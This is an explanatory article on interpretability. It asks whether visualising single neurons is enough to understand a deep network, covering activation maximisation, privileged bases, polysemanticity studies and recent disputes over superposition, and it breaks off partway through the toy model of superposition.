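# Is visualising single neurons enough? Sparse autoencoders and other ways to decompose a deep network

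## Units, directions and the pictures used to read them

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Training sets the strengths of the connections between the layers. No programmer decides what any part of the network should compute, so anyone who wants to know what a trained network has learned has to inspect it.

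One of the oldest ways to inspect a neural network comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from a cell in a cat's visual cortex while they showed the animal images, and found that the cell fired strongly in response to edges at a particular angle. Researchers do much the same with artificial networks, as *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) explains. They find the inputs that most excite one computing element, then look for what those inputs have in common. The method assumes that a single element is the right thing to study.

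### Units, layers and activation vectors

Each layer of a deep network consists of units, also called neurons. A unit takes the outputs of the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the unit's activation. For an input x, the activations of a layer's n units form a list of n numbers, the activation vector a(x). We can picture this vector as a point in a space with n axes, one for each unit.

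A convolutional network, the type used in most of the classic work on image networks, applies the same weights at every position in the image, so it has many copies of each detector, such as one for a left-facing curve. The copies of one detector make up a channel, and people who study image networks usually mean a whole channel when they say "unit". In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) made most of their pictures for channels of GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories.

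Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have a different layout. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. Each layer has two blocks that read from the stream and add something back to it:

- An attention block moves information from one token position to another.
- A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately.

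If r is the residual stream at one position when the MLP reads it, the MLP in its standard form adds

W₂ σ(W₁r + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, b₁ and b₂ are constant vectors, and σ is the nonlinear function. W₁ has one row for each hidden unit, so W₁r + b₁ gives every unit its weighted sum. Then σ turns each sum into an activation, and W₂ converts the list of activations back into a vector of the same size as the stream. The "neurons" of a language model are these hidden units, between W₁ and W₂. There are usually several times as many of them as there are coordinates in the residual stream.

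Many recent models, including Llama 3, use gated units. Each unit computes two weighted sums, passes one through the nonlinear function and multiplies the result by the other. The product can be strongly negative or strongly positive, so each unit has two extremes to inspect.

### Two ways to visualise a unit

The first way is to build an input from scratch. This is activation maximisation, which Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and others introduced in 2009. In the form that most later work uses, the aim is to find

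x* = arg max over x of [ aᵢ(x) − R(x) ]

that is, the input x that makes the activation aᵢ of unit i as large as possible, after subtracting a penalty R(x) for inputs that look unnatural. The search normally starts from an image of random noise. A program works out how the activation would change if each pixel changed slightly, moves all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the score, and repeats:

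xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁ ∂aᵢ/∂x − ε₂ ∂R/∂x

Here ε₁ and ε₂ set the step sizes. The calculation is the same kind used to train a network, except that it changes the input and keeps the weights fixed.

Without the penalty, the search tends to end in fine-grained noise that strongly activates the unit but that people can't recognise as anything. Nguyen and colleagues show one such image that a network classifies as a bell pepper. Some researchers penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image a little at every step. Others shift, rotate or rescale it at random, so that only patterns that survive small changes remain. A more elaborate method searches only among images that a separate generator network can produce. This gives the most realistic pictures, but makes it hard to tell how much of a picture reflects the unit and how much the generator. Every setting of the penalty influences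 the picture, so two people can get rather different pictures of the same unit.

The second way is to look through real data. A researcher runs a large collection of inputs through the network and looks at the ones that activate the unit most. For image networks, researchers commonly show the top nine images. For language models, they show the top passages, with the token that triggered the unit marked in each. Researchers rely heavily on this method for text because tokens come from a fixed list, so they can't change a word slightly the way they can change a pixel.

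Real examples and synthesised images each make up for some of the other's weaknesses. If the top images for a unit all show a bird on a branch, the photographs alone cannot show whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch. A synthesised image is better here, because everything in it was added because it raised the activation or lowered the penalty. However, real examples show how the unit responds to inputs the network actually receives, and a researcher can look further down the list to see what activates the unit moderately, which a single optimised image leaves out.

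Another weakness of activation maximisation is that raising one unit's activation often raises that of others too. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of the output unit for "hartebeest", an African antelope. An image that maximises this unit is likely to excite the unit for "impala" strongly as well. The image then shows what the two units share, and may miss what is specific to the hartebeest unit.

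### From units to directions

Nothing in either method requires a single unit. Take any list of n weights, v, one for each unit in the layer, and add up the activations with those weights:

v·a(x) = v₁a₁(x) + v₂a₂(x) + … + vₙaₙ(x)

The result is again one number for each input. The vector v is a direction in the space of activation vectors, and v·a(x) measures how far the point a(x) lies along it. A unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. To visualise a direction, one replaces aᵢ(x) by v·a(x) in the formula for activation maximisation, or sorts the dataset by v·a(x). In a simple example from *Feature Visualization*, adding a unit for black-and-white images to a unit for mosaics gives a direction whose picture is a black-and-white mosaic.

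Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared the two versions, one using a unit's axis and the other an arbitrary direction v. They pointed out that the usual practice of looking only at single units relies on the assumption that the units "form a distinguished basis", a set of directions better suited than others to reading the layer.

A basis is a set of directions used to describe the layer. The unit basis uses the n units themselves. Rotating the axes gives n other directions that describe the same activation vectors just as completely, since the coordinates in one basis can be calculated from those in the other. A description can also use many more than n directions, as when a sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of them from the activations.

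So a clear picture of a unit is, on its own, weak evidence that the unit is special. We also need to know how clear the pictures of other directions would be. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) set out two rival hypotheses. The first is that understandable concepts lie along most directions, so units give clear pictures only because almost any direction would. The second is that such directions are unusual and training has aligned the units with them. If the axes are randomly rotated, overall interpretability should stay the same under the first hypothesis and fall under the second.

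### Why some axes might be special

A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, whether or not any single unit carries it. In certain layers, there is a theoretical reason to expect features to line up with the unit axes. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a basis privileged when something in the architecture treats its axes differently from other directions, in a way that encourages this alignment.

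The word embeddings in many language systems have no privileged basis. These systems represent each word by a vector, its embedding, and then multiply that vector by a matrix of weights. If we apply an invertible transformation M to every embedding and build its inverse, M⁻¹, into the weights, the two cancel and the model's outputs stay exactly the same. But every coordinate of the embeddings has changed, so there was never a reason to think that coordinate 17 stood for anything. Such a space may well have meaningful directions, such as the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman", but there is no reason to expect them to line up with an axis.

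When a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, rotating the vector before applying the function and rotating it back afterwards can change the result. Suppose a layer has two units whose weighted sums are (1, −1). The ReLU turns this into (1, 0). Rotating the vector by 45 degrees first gives about (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged because it has no negative entry, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The axes along which the ReLU acts are therefore part of how the network computes.

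Units in convolutional networks and hidden units in transformer MLPs sit in a privileged basis. In theory, the residual stream does not have one, because the blocks read from it and write to it through matrices that could absorb any rotation. In trained transformers, however, a few residual-stream coordinates take unusually large values. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) provisionally attribute this to Adam, a training algorithm that adjusts its step size separately for each coordinate.

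The output of an MLP block, after W₂, has no privileged basis either, and this affects how to read comparisons between units and learned features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier work used the coordinates of the MLP output as its baseline, while they use the hidden activations before W₂. Both are called "neurons", but only the hidden activations have an architectural reason to be readable one at a time.

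A privileged basis makes features more likely to align with units but does not guarantee that they will. They may fail to align for other reasons, above all superposition, in which a network is hypothesised to represent more features than it has units. Elhage and colleagues treat a privileged basis as the minimum condition for meaningfully asking whether a unit is interpretable.

### What makes a unit fire and what it adds

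Both methods of visualisation show which inputs make a unit fire, but not how its firing affects later layers. To study that effect in an image network, one can look at the later units that take input from it, which *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) calls its clients. A unit that detects curves, for instance, may have clients that detect circles and spirals.

In a transformer, each hidden unit has one corresponding column of W₂. When the unit fires, it adds that column, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. Only the activation varies between inputs, and if it is negative, the unit subtracts a multiple of the column. Researchers can interpret this fixed vector on its own, for example by working out which tokens it makes the model more likely to produce.

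A unit's inputs and outputs can give quite different impressions of what it does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a unit in a Llama model that fires for a prompt about a password-cracking program and also for a prompt about the author of a Gospel. The prompts look unrelated, but the unit promotes the token "John" in both cases. The program is John the Ripper, and the Gospel is the Gospel of John.

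### What "ambiguous" can mean

A unit is monosemantic if it responds to one thing, and polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues call a unit multifaceted, but not polysemantic, if it responds to one thing in many forms, such as a dog's head seen from any angle.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use a stricter definition. They call a unit polysemantic if two distinct concepts each produce a large activation and changing those activations affects the model's behaviour with respect to both concepts. Two seemingly unrelated groups of top examples would not be enough to show this. Under either definition, the verdict depends on where one concept ends and another begins. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, observe that responses that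 look unrelated may turn out to share a regularity once the computation behind them is better understood. This makes the "John" unit hard to classify.

"Ambiguous" is a looser word that people use for several problems. One is that a single picture can leave out some of the things that excite the unit. Ordinary activation maximisation returns one extreme input, which is enough only if the unit has one kind of trigger. *Feature Visualization* includes a unit whose picture suggests the top of a dog's head. When several pictures were optimised to differ from one another, some had no eyes, and fur texture became the better description. The top nine photographs can also leave out triggers if they all happen to show the same kind.

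A different problem arises when the top examples are all in view but seem to have nothing in common. The unit may be polysemantic, or the observer may have missed what the examples share. More pictures of the same unit help with hidden triggers, but if the triggers are unrelated, they will only show that more clearly. In that case the remedy, if there is one, is to look along another direction.

Finally, a picture can look clear and still fail to predict how the unit responds to real inputs. An optimised image is an extreme case, often unlike anything in the data, and the unit may mostly respond to less extreme inputs. Researchers can test a picture by showing it to people and asking which of two ordinary photographs activates the unit more. If people can't choose correctly, the picture is a poor guide to the unit, even if they all agree on what it depicts.

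The question is whether the directions given by single units are good enough for understanding what a deep network represents and computes. If they are not, we also need to know which other directions are better and how to tell.

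## What close inspection of single units has found

The best evidence that single units are worth studying comes from a small family of curve detectors in InceptionV1. They are in layer 3b, fairly early in the network, and each responds most strongly to curves at a different angle. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues supported this interpretation with several kinds of evidence, most of which involve more than looking at pictures.

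The synthesised image for each of these units shows a curve, as do the photographs that excite it most. Simple curves drawn by a program also excite it. When the researchers took a photograph that made one unit fire and gradually rotated it, that unit stopped firing and the unit for the next angle started. The weights are also what one would expect of a curve detector, since each unit adds up the outputs of earlier units that detect lines and smaller curves along an arc, and subtracts the outputs of those that detect lines and curves pointing the wrong way. The researchers then set the weights of such a detector by hand, using only their understanding of this method, and its responses came close to those of the trained units.

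In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues also sorted by hand images that excited a curve unit to different degrees. Strong activations came almost entirely from curves at the expected angle, while weak ones came from a mixture of things. So even for a very clean unit, a description of what it responds to depends on how weak an activation one includes. The same choice strongly affects counts of readable units in language models.

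### The cat-and-car unit and the car hidden among dogs

The best-known ambiguous unit is number 55 in layer 4e, much deeper in the same network. *Feature Visualization* includes several pictures of it, optimised to differ from one another, which show car bodies and two kinds of animal face. Olah and colleagues returned to this unit in *Zoom In* and considered whether cat faces and car fronts might share some subtle property. They rejected the idea because the pictures contained parts as specific as a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and the shiny front of a car.

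*Zoom In* also described a circuit that seemed to explain how such mixtures come about. One unit in layer 4c detects cars, and its weights are easy to follow because it responds to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the car signal is spread across several units instead of kept in one, with strong connections to a number of units that seemed mainly to detect dogs.

Olah and colleagues interpreted this as a way of saving space. Cars and dogs rarely appear at the same position in an image, so the dog units can carry a car signal when there is no dog. Suppose a car raises each of four dog units to 0.3, while a dog raises one of them to 1 and leaves the others at 0. A later unit that adds up the four and fires only above 1.1 will respond to the car, which totals 1.2, but not to the dog, which totals 1. The network can then still detect the car, though no single unit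 in the dog units' layer stands for it. Olah and colleagues called this superposition.

### The "grocery store" unit

A unit can produce a confusing picture even when the things it responds to are related. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) gives the example of an image classifier's output units, each of which stands for a whole category of photograph. The unit for "grocery store" has to respond both to rows of fruit and vegetables and to a shopfront seen from the street. Activation maximisation that starts from noise may produce a jumble of the two, because nothing makes it settle on one.

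Their remedy is to find the different kinds of image first and then synthesise a picture of each:

1. Collect images that excite the unit. For an output unit, the training photographs of its category will do.
2. Run each image through the network and record its activation vector in a late hidden layer. Images with similar contents tend to have similar vectors there, even when their pixels differ.
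3. Compress the vectors and place them on a two-dimensional map with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar vectors close together.
4. Divide the map into k groups with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the middle of its points, and repeats.
5. Average the pixels of the images nearest the centre of each group. This gives a blurred image with roughly the right colours and layout.
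6. Start activation maximisation from that average instead of from noise.

The search maximises the same score for every group, and only the starting image x₀ differs. Because the search climbs towards a nearby peak, different starts can lead to different pictures. Nguyen and colleagues' released code includes ten average images for each of two categories, bell pepper and movie theater. They show eight pictures for the grocery store unit and report that separating the kinds of image gives better colours and a more coherent layout.

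Some of what appears in the procedure's final picture comes from the average image rather than the unit. The researcher also chooses the number of groups, and k-means will return ten groups whether or not the images fall into ten kinds. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations*, point out that earlier attempts to show several facets of a unit depended on where the search started or on random sampling. They argue that a unit is best characterised by the whole set of images that strongly excite it, because this set also shows what can change without affecting the response.

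Grouping the images wouldn't have settled the dispute over the cat-and-car unit. It would presumably return some groups of cats and some of cars, just as it returns produce and shopfronts for the grocery store unit. We call produce and shopfronts two facets of one thing because they share a category label. Hidden units have no labels, so somebody has to decide whether their groups belong together.

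### Do other directions look just as clear?

A random direction, meaning a random weighted combination of a layer's units, is a useful control for any claim about single units. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues tested this control on a network trained on handwritten digits and on AlexNet, an early and influential image classifier. From images that the networks hadn't seen in training, they found those that most strongly activated a unit, then did the same for random directions. The top images for the random directions had as much in common as those for the units. One unit in AlexNet picked out white flowers, while one random direction picked out white dogs and another picked out spread-out shapes. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the unit basis was no better than a random basis for inspecting a layer, and that the meaning was in the layer's activation space as a whole.

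Bau and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion four years later in *Network Dissection*. They used a dataset in which people had marked the pixels belonging to each of more than a thousand concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours. For each unit, they took the image regions where its activation was in the top 0.5%, and measured how well these regions matched the marked regions for each concept:

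IoU = (area in both regions) / (area in either region)

Network Dissection counted a unit as a detector for a concept if the intersection over union between the image regions where the unit was highly active and the regions labelled with the concept was above 0.04. It then counted how many different concepts had at least one detector.

For the rotation test, Bau and colleagues used the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, which has 256 units. They applied a random rotation to the activation vectors and repeated the count for the 256 new directions. The rotated layer contained the same information, but the number of different concepts with a detector fell by about 80%. They also tried partial rotations, and the number fell steadily as the rotation increased.

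Much of the disagreement arises because the two groups defined success differently. In the earlier test, a direction passed if an observer could say what a handful of top images had in common. In *Network Dissection*, it had to match a concept on a fixed list, at the right place in the image, over a much larger set of activations. A direction for "spread-out shapes" can pass the first test and fail the second, because nobody had labelled spread-out shapes in the dataset. But the fixed list must have missed some sensible units as well as some sensible directions, so missing labels probably can't explain a drop of 80%.

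The first test was also easy to pass for a geometric reason. The top few images along any direction have activation vectors at the outer edge of the cloud of such vectors, where they are often close together. Images with similar activation vectors tend to look alike, so a random direction will often have top images that share something, even if it responds to a mix of other things slightly further down the ranking. *Feature Visualization* found that random directions often looked interpretable, but less often than units did, which is consistent with both findings.

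Units did better than random mixtures in these results, but that doesn't show they are the best available directions, because neither group searched for better ones. A sparse autoencoder does search for them, so comparing units with a random rotation is a rather weak test.

### How clear pictures and examples can mislead

In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether a synthesised picture shows how a network handles real images. They first showed that the picture could be made almost arbitrary. They gave a network a small circuit that could tell photographs from the artificial images that arise during activation maximisation. The unit worked as before on photographs, but on artificial images the circuit took over and steered the search towards a picture the researchers had chosen in advance. The picture would have misled anyone about the unit, although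 the network's behaviour on photographs hardly changed.

Geirhos and colleagues ran a different test on InceptionV1, which nobody had tampered with. In each layer, they compared the activations produced by a synthesised picture of a category with those produced by real photographs of that category. Through much of the network, the two differed about as much as the activations for photographs of different categories do. They became similar only towards the end. The picture therefore excites the right output unit, but by a different route from real images. This is a problem for using the picture to explain how the network recognises, say, a grocery store. It is less of a problem for the curve detectors, because photographs, drawn curves and weights provide independent evidence about them.

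Real examples avoid this problem, but they can also mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran several collections of text through BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and read the sentences that most activated a given unit. The top sentences from one collection often shared an obvious theme, but those from another collection often shared a different theme for the same unit. Someone who had looked at only one collection would have been confident in a wrong explanation of what the unit responds to.

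Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this to the same geometry that makes random directions look clear. Each collection covers only a small part of possible English, and sentences that are close together in the model's activation space tend to have similar meanings. The top sentences in one collection often come from one region of that space, so their shared theme comes from that region rather than from the unit. The same illusion appeared for linear combinations of units, so studying other directions doesn't remove it.

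The "units" in that work were coordinates of the vectors that BERT's layers pass on, not the hidden units inside its MLPs. There is less reason to expect those coordinates to be meaningful, so the results may overstate the problem for hidden units. For both, the remedy is to test an explanation on text from a different source.

### An index of polysemanticity

All of these cases depend on someone looking at images or sentences and deciding whether they belong together. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, tried to replace this judgement with a score. They applied it to channels in two late stages (layer3 and layer4) of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier.

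For each channel, they find the 50 image patches that excite it most. They turn each patch into a vector with CLIP, a separate model that places images and their descriptions in a shared space. They then divide the patches into between two and five clusters and compute three quantities:

- S measures how well separated the clusters are. If a is a patch's average distance to the others in its own cluster, and b is its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster, the patch scores (b − a)/max(a, b). S is the average over all patches for the best number of clusters, or zero if that average is negative.
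- Q measures how closely the clusters match the category labels of the images that the patches came from.
- D measures how clearly CLIP can name each cluster. It is the gap between the best-matching and second-best-matching descriptions, averaged over the clusters.

Gupta and Kumar compare each quantity with the values it takes on scrambled data, and convert the result to a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no better than chance. The index is the product of the three:

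PSI = Ŝ · Q̂ · D̂

The index multiplies the three scores, so a channel needs good scores on all three to get a high index. A channel with three chance-level scores would get 0.125.

The index separated late-stage channels from the scrambled data with an AUROC of about 0.99, meaning that a randomly chosen channel would score higher than a randomly chosen scrambled example about 99% of the time. Channels in layer4 scored much higher than those in layer3, which Gupta and Kumar take to mean that polysemanticity increases with depth.

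One reason to doubt that reading is a flaw in how S is calibrated. Its scrambled data is the same set of patch vectors, all rotated together. Rotation doesn't change the distances between them, so the clusters are just as well separated. Apart from variation in how the clustering algorithm starts, Ŝ should therefore be about 0.5 for every channel, however well its patches cluster, and the index depends almost entirely on Q and D.

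The index also rewards a unit for having several nameable groups, whether or not the groups are related. Gupta and Kumar want D to pick up distinctions as fine as dog faces and dog legs, so a unit for dogs in general could get a high score, as could the grocery store unit. The increase with depth may also have a simpler explanation. Later stages of a classifier increasingly sort images by category, so clusters of top patches will match category labels better there, and Q will rise even if no unit mixes unrelated things.

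Gupta and Kumar use a patch-swap test to check whether the clusters they found for a channel are related to what activates it. They take an image, find the patch that most activates the channel, and replace it with a patch that fits one of the channel's clusters. They compare the resulting change in activation with several controls, including patches that don't fit the cluster, random patches, patches in shuffled positions and changes elsewhere in the image. Patches that fit the cluster raised the activation significantly more than any control.

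This is good evidence that the content of the patches drives the unit, and that the clusters aren't an accident of the surrounding images. But the patches were chosen because they excite the unit, so the result isn't very surprising. It also doesn't show whether two clusters represent two concepts or one. Answering that would require knowing what later layers do with the unit's output in each case.

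### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped introduce the cat-and-car unit and the car-in-dogs circuit, withdrew his interpretation of both. He had worked on *Zoom In* at OpenAI and was by then at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers, including himself, misread the evidence for superposition in InceptionV1, and that most units in modern networks are readable. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

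On the new reading, the cat-and-car unit detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. A Chinese news account of the essay, Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, describes how Cammarata reached this conclusion. He adjusted the penalties in activation maximisation to keep the search closer to the activations that real images produce, a response to the kind of problem Geirhos and colleagues had found. He also looked at which images inhibit the unit. A unit with a ReLU outputs zero for such images, but the weighted sum before the ReLU still shows how strongly they inhibit it. The pointed face of a fox, a burst of flame and the V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat excite the unit, while round faces, balls and wheels inhibit it.

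The fireboat and the flame matter most, since they are neither cats nor cars and nobody would have predicted them from the old description. The whiskers and fur in the earlier pictures would then be a side effect of the search. The training data contains many cats and dogs, and an unconstrained search may drift towards them because so much of the network responds to their details. The case would be even stronger with the kind of evidence that exists for curves, such as the unit's response to plain drawn Vs at different angles and widths.

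Cammarata reports a more decisive problem for the car-in-dogs circuit: nothing in the network reads the combination of dog units that supposedly carries the car signal. If the network did store a car signal there, some later unit would have to recover it, as the unit with a threshold of 1.1 does in the example above. According to Leiphone, Cammarata found that the supposed dog units respond to things that face the camera and look symmetrical from the front, as dogs and cars in photographs often do. The car unit's connections to them would then be an ordinary step in working out which way the car is facing. Cammarata adds that he never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of none that has been published.

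He proposes that most apparent mixtures come from what he calls recursive generalization rather than superposition. During training, a unit that responds to one trigger comes to respond to related ones, and then to others related to those. One unit in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished unit would find two seemingly unrelated triggers, but watching it develop would show how each followed from the last.

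Superposition and recursive generalization both allow one unit to respond to things that look unrelated, but they explain the grouping differently. In superposition, almost any features can share a unit as long as they rarely occur at the same time, so the grouping carries little information about what they mean. Recursive generalization instead requires a chain of related steps connecting them. Researchers can test this by saving copies of a network during training and checking whether the intermediate steps appeared. A chain worked out afterwards from the finished unit is weak evidence, because almost any two things can be connected with enough steps.

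#### Retraining InceptionV1

The last layer of InceptionV1 had always been the hardest to interpret, with almost no units that researchers could easily understand. Cammarata attributes this to problems in the architecture, which made the later layers "overflow", and to the weak tools of the time, which made those layers look worse. He retrained the network with the same model size and training data, but added architectural improvements that other researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99–100% of the last layer's units are easy to interpret in the new version.

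He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that units in smaller networks covered broader categories. For example, a smaller network had one unit for many kinds of car where a larger network had separate units for each kind. On the superposition account, a smaller network should instead have to pack more unrelated things into each unit. Leiphone describes a more extreme version, in which he cut layer 3b from 480 units to ten and trained the network from scratch. All ten units were readable, and a single unit for curves and rings had replaced the whole family of curve detectors.

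This counts against the idea that networks start mixing unrelated features as soon as they run short of units. But layer 3b is a fairly easy case, because curves at neighbouring angles merge naturally into a broader category. It would be harder to find a sensible category that covers everything a late layer has to distinguish.

A cleaner, retrained network also doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing one. When Cammarata retrained the original architecture, its deep layers were still messy. He followed the least readable units he could find and saw them spread into reasonable, neighbouring territory, so he no longer considers them arbitrary. But a unit that has spread a long way is still hard to read.

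#### The audit of Qwen3-32B

Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models. Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has gated units, each with a positive and a negative extreme. He calls these the unit's poles and counts them separately. In preliminary audits, he and his colleagues estimate that:

- about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots;
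- about 7% have two related jobs;
- about 2–4% are not yet understood.

These figures are far higher than earlier ones. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues rated units in a small one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median unit scored 0. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 explain the units of GPT-2 XL. By their most generous measure, about 1.7% of the units were interpretable.

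The 1.7% and the 90% measure different things. In 2023, an explanation counted only if it predicted more than half of the variation in a unit's activation from one token to the next, including weak activations. The new audit requires a pole to have one main job, which is an easier condition to meet. The models and tools also differ. Some of the improvement may be real, but comparing the two percentages can't show how much.

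Counting poles instead of units also makes the result look slightly better. A unit with one job at its positive pole and a different job at its negative pole counts as two successes in the 90%, even though it does two things. If the two poles of each unit were independent, only about 81% of units would have one main job at each pole.

Cammarata acknowledges that the share depends on how weak an activation one includes and on what one counts as a single thing. For example, a unit for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its apparently unrelated activations came where the next word was "boat", which the audit tool had missed because it looked only at the preceding text. When he examined smaller samples more closely and considered only strong activations, about 97% of units were not arbitrary mixtures. He describes any single score as a rough guide to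 a network's state.

### Which units people look at, and what counts as one thing

Researchers studied the curve detectors so closely because they were unusually clean, and the cat-and-car unit became famous because it was strange, so the famous units aren't a random sample. One thoroughly understood unit is enough to refute the claim that all units are meaningless, and one truly mixed unit would refute the claim that all are clean, but neither would show how common such units are. Even so, much of the field seems to have generalised from the car-in-dogs circuit, and a new explanation of that circuit doesn't show how many other units also have explanations.

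Audits of whole layers or random samples address this problem. Goodfire's follow-up work supports part of the essay but qualifies it. In the language model that Tigges and colleagues studied, most units have a single role or one that matters far more than the rest, but some are "genuinely polysemantic".

Other researchers are more sceptical about how far the essay's cases generalise. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, quotes several of them. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall picture much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of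 a leading model's inner workings. Cammarata says that some readers have taken his claims too far, and that it remains unclear how much combinations of units matter.

Hilton's figure and the 90% can both be roughly right, since describing most units one at a time is far from understanding what they do together. The amount to describe also grows with the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many units 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

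The other difficulty is that the observer decides what counts as one thing, and a larger sample doesn't help with that. The same unit can be described as responding to two things, "cat faces and car fronts", or to one, "V shapes". Almost any two groups of images have some property in common, so finding one they share is not enough. The new description has to predict something that the old one doesn't, as "V shapes" does for fireboats. It should also rule things out, so if the unit ignored most V shapes that weren't cats or cars, the older description would be better.

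It also matters whether a unit contributes its different concepts at the same time. Shone and Dunlap looked at what units add to a language model's output and found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A unit can therefore contribute several concepts across a whole dataset but only one on a given input. Such a unit is ambiguous if the aim is to give it a single label, but this may not be a problem when explaining one particular output.

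Some choices about what to count as one thing seem to have no right answer, such as whether closely related idioms in two languages are one job or two. Cammarata doubts that much in interpretability depends on these choices. He thinks the important question is why two things share a unit. A researcher can learn something from the grouping if they share it because they are related, but if they share it only because they rarely occur at the same time, the grouping reveals almost nothing and the researcher has to separate them before studying either.

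## Why one unit could carry several features: theory and toy models

Cammarata's new interpretation of the car and dog units removes the best-known example of superposition in a trained network, but the theory has other support. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks on artificial data and found that these networks pack more features into a layer than it has dimensions, under conditions that can be worked out with fairly simple mathematics.

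The superposition hypothesis rests on two assumptions. One is that each feature has a direction in the layer's activation space, and that the activation vector is a sum of the directions of whatever features are present:

a = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

Here xᵢ is the strength of feature i and Wᵢ is its direction. The other is that the network has more useful features than the layer has dimensions. The directions then can't all be at right angles to each other, so the presence of one feature looks like the faint presence of others, which is called interference. Most units will also contribute to several directions, which makes them polysemantic.

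The word "superposition" has an older meaning that covers only the adding up. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) explains that Paul Smolensky used it in 1990 for systems in which the representation of "A and B" is the sum of the representations of A and B. In the paper's example from an image network, the activation vector for a picture of an elephant plus the vector for a picture of a pink ball came close to the vector for a picture of both. Ten more examples supported the result, while adding the raw pixels gave no significant match. This is evidence for the first assumption but not the second, since adding works just as well when every feature has its own dimension.

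### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues' toy network has to squeeze n numbers through a layer with only m dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and then rebuild them. Each of the n numbers counts as a feature by definition. It is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions W₁ to Wₙ. To rebuild feature i, the network measures how far h lies along Wᵢ, adds a constant bᵢ (the bias), and applies the ReLU. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by the importance Iᵢ of each feature:

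L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

If we leave out the ReLU, the network gives the m most important features a dimension each and drops the rest, however sparse they are. Its loss then behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second is the penalty for interference. In a network without a ReLU, representing more features than fit at right angles never has a net benefit.

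The ReLU changes the second sum. When only feature i is active, at full strength, the interference term becomes Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)². The ReLU turns a negative overlap into zero, so it no longer adds to the loss. With a slightly negative bias, small positive overlaps also become zero.

### Five features in two dimensions

The smallest interesting case has five equally important features and two dimensions. When each feature was active 5% of the time, the trained network arranged the five directions as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and the others are 144° apart. If the directions have length 1, their overlaps are the cosines of these angles:

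cos 72° ≈ 0.31  cos 144° ≈ −0.81

Suppose feature 1 is active at strength 1 and the others are off. Measuring h along each of the five directions gives

(1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31)

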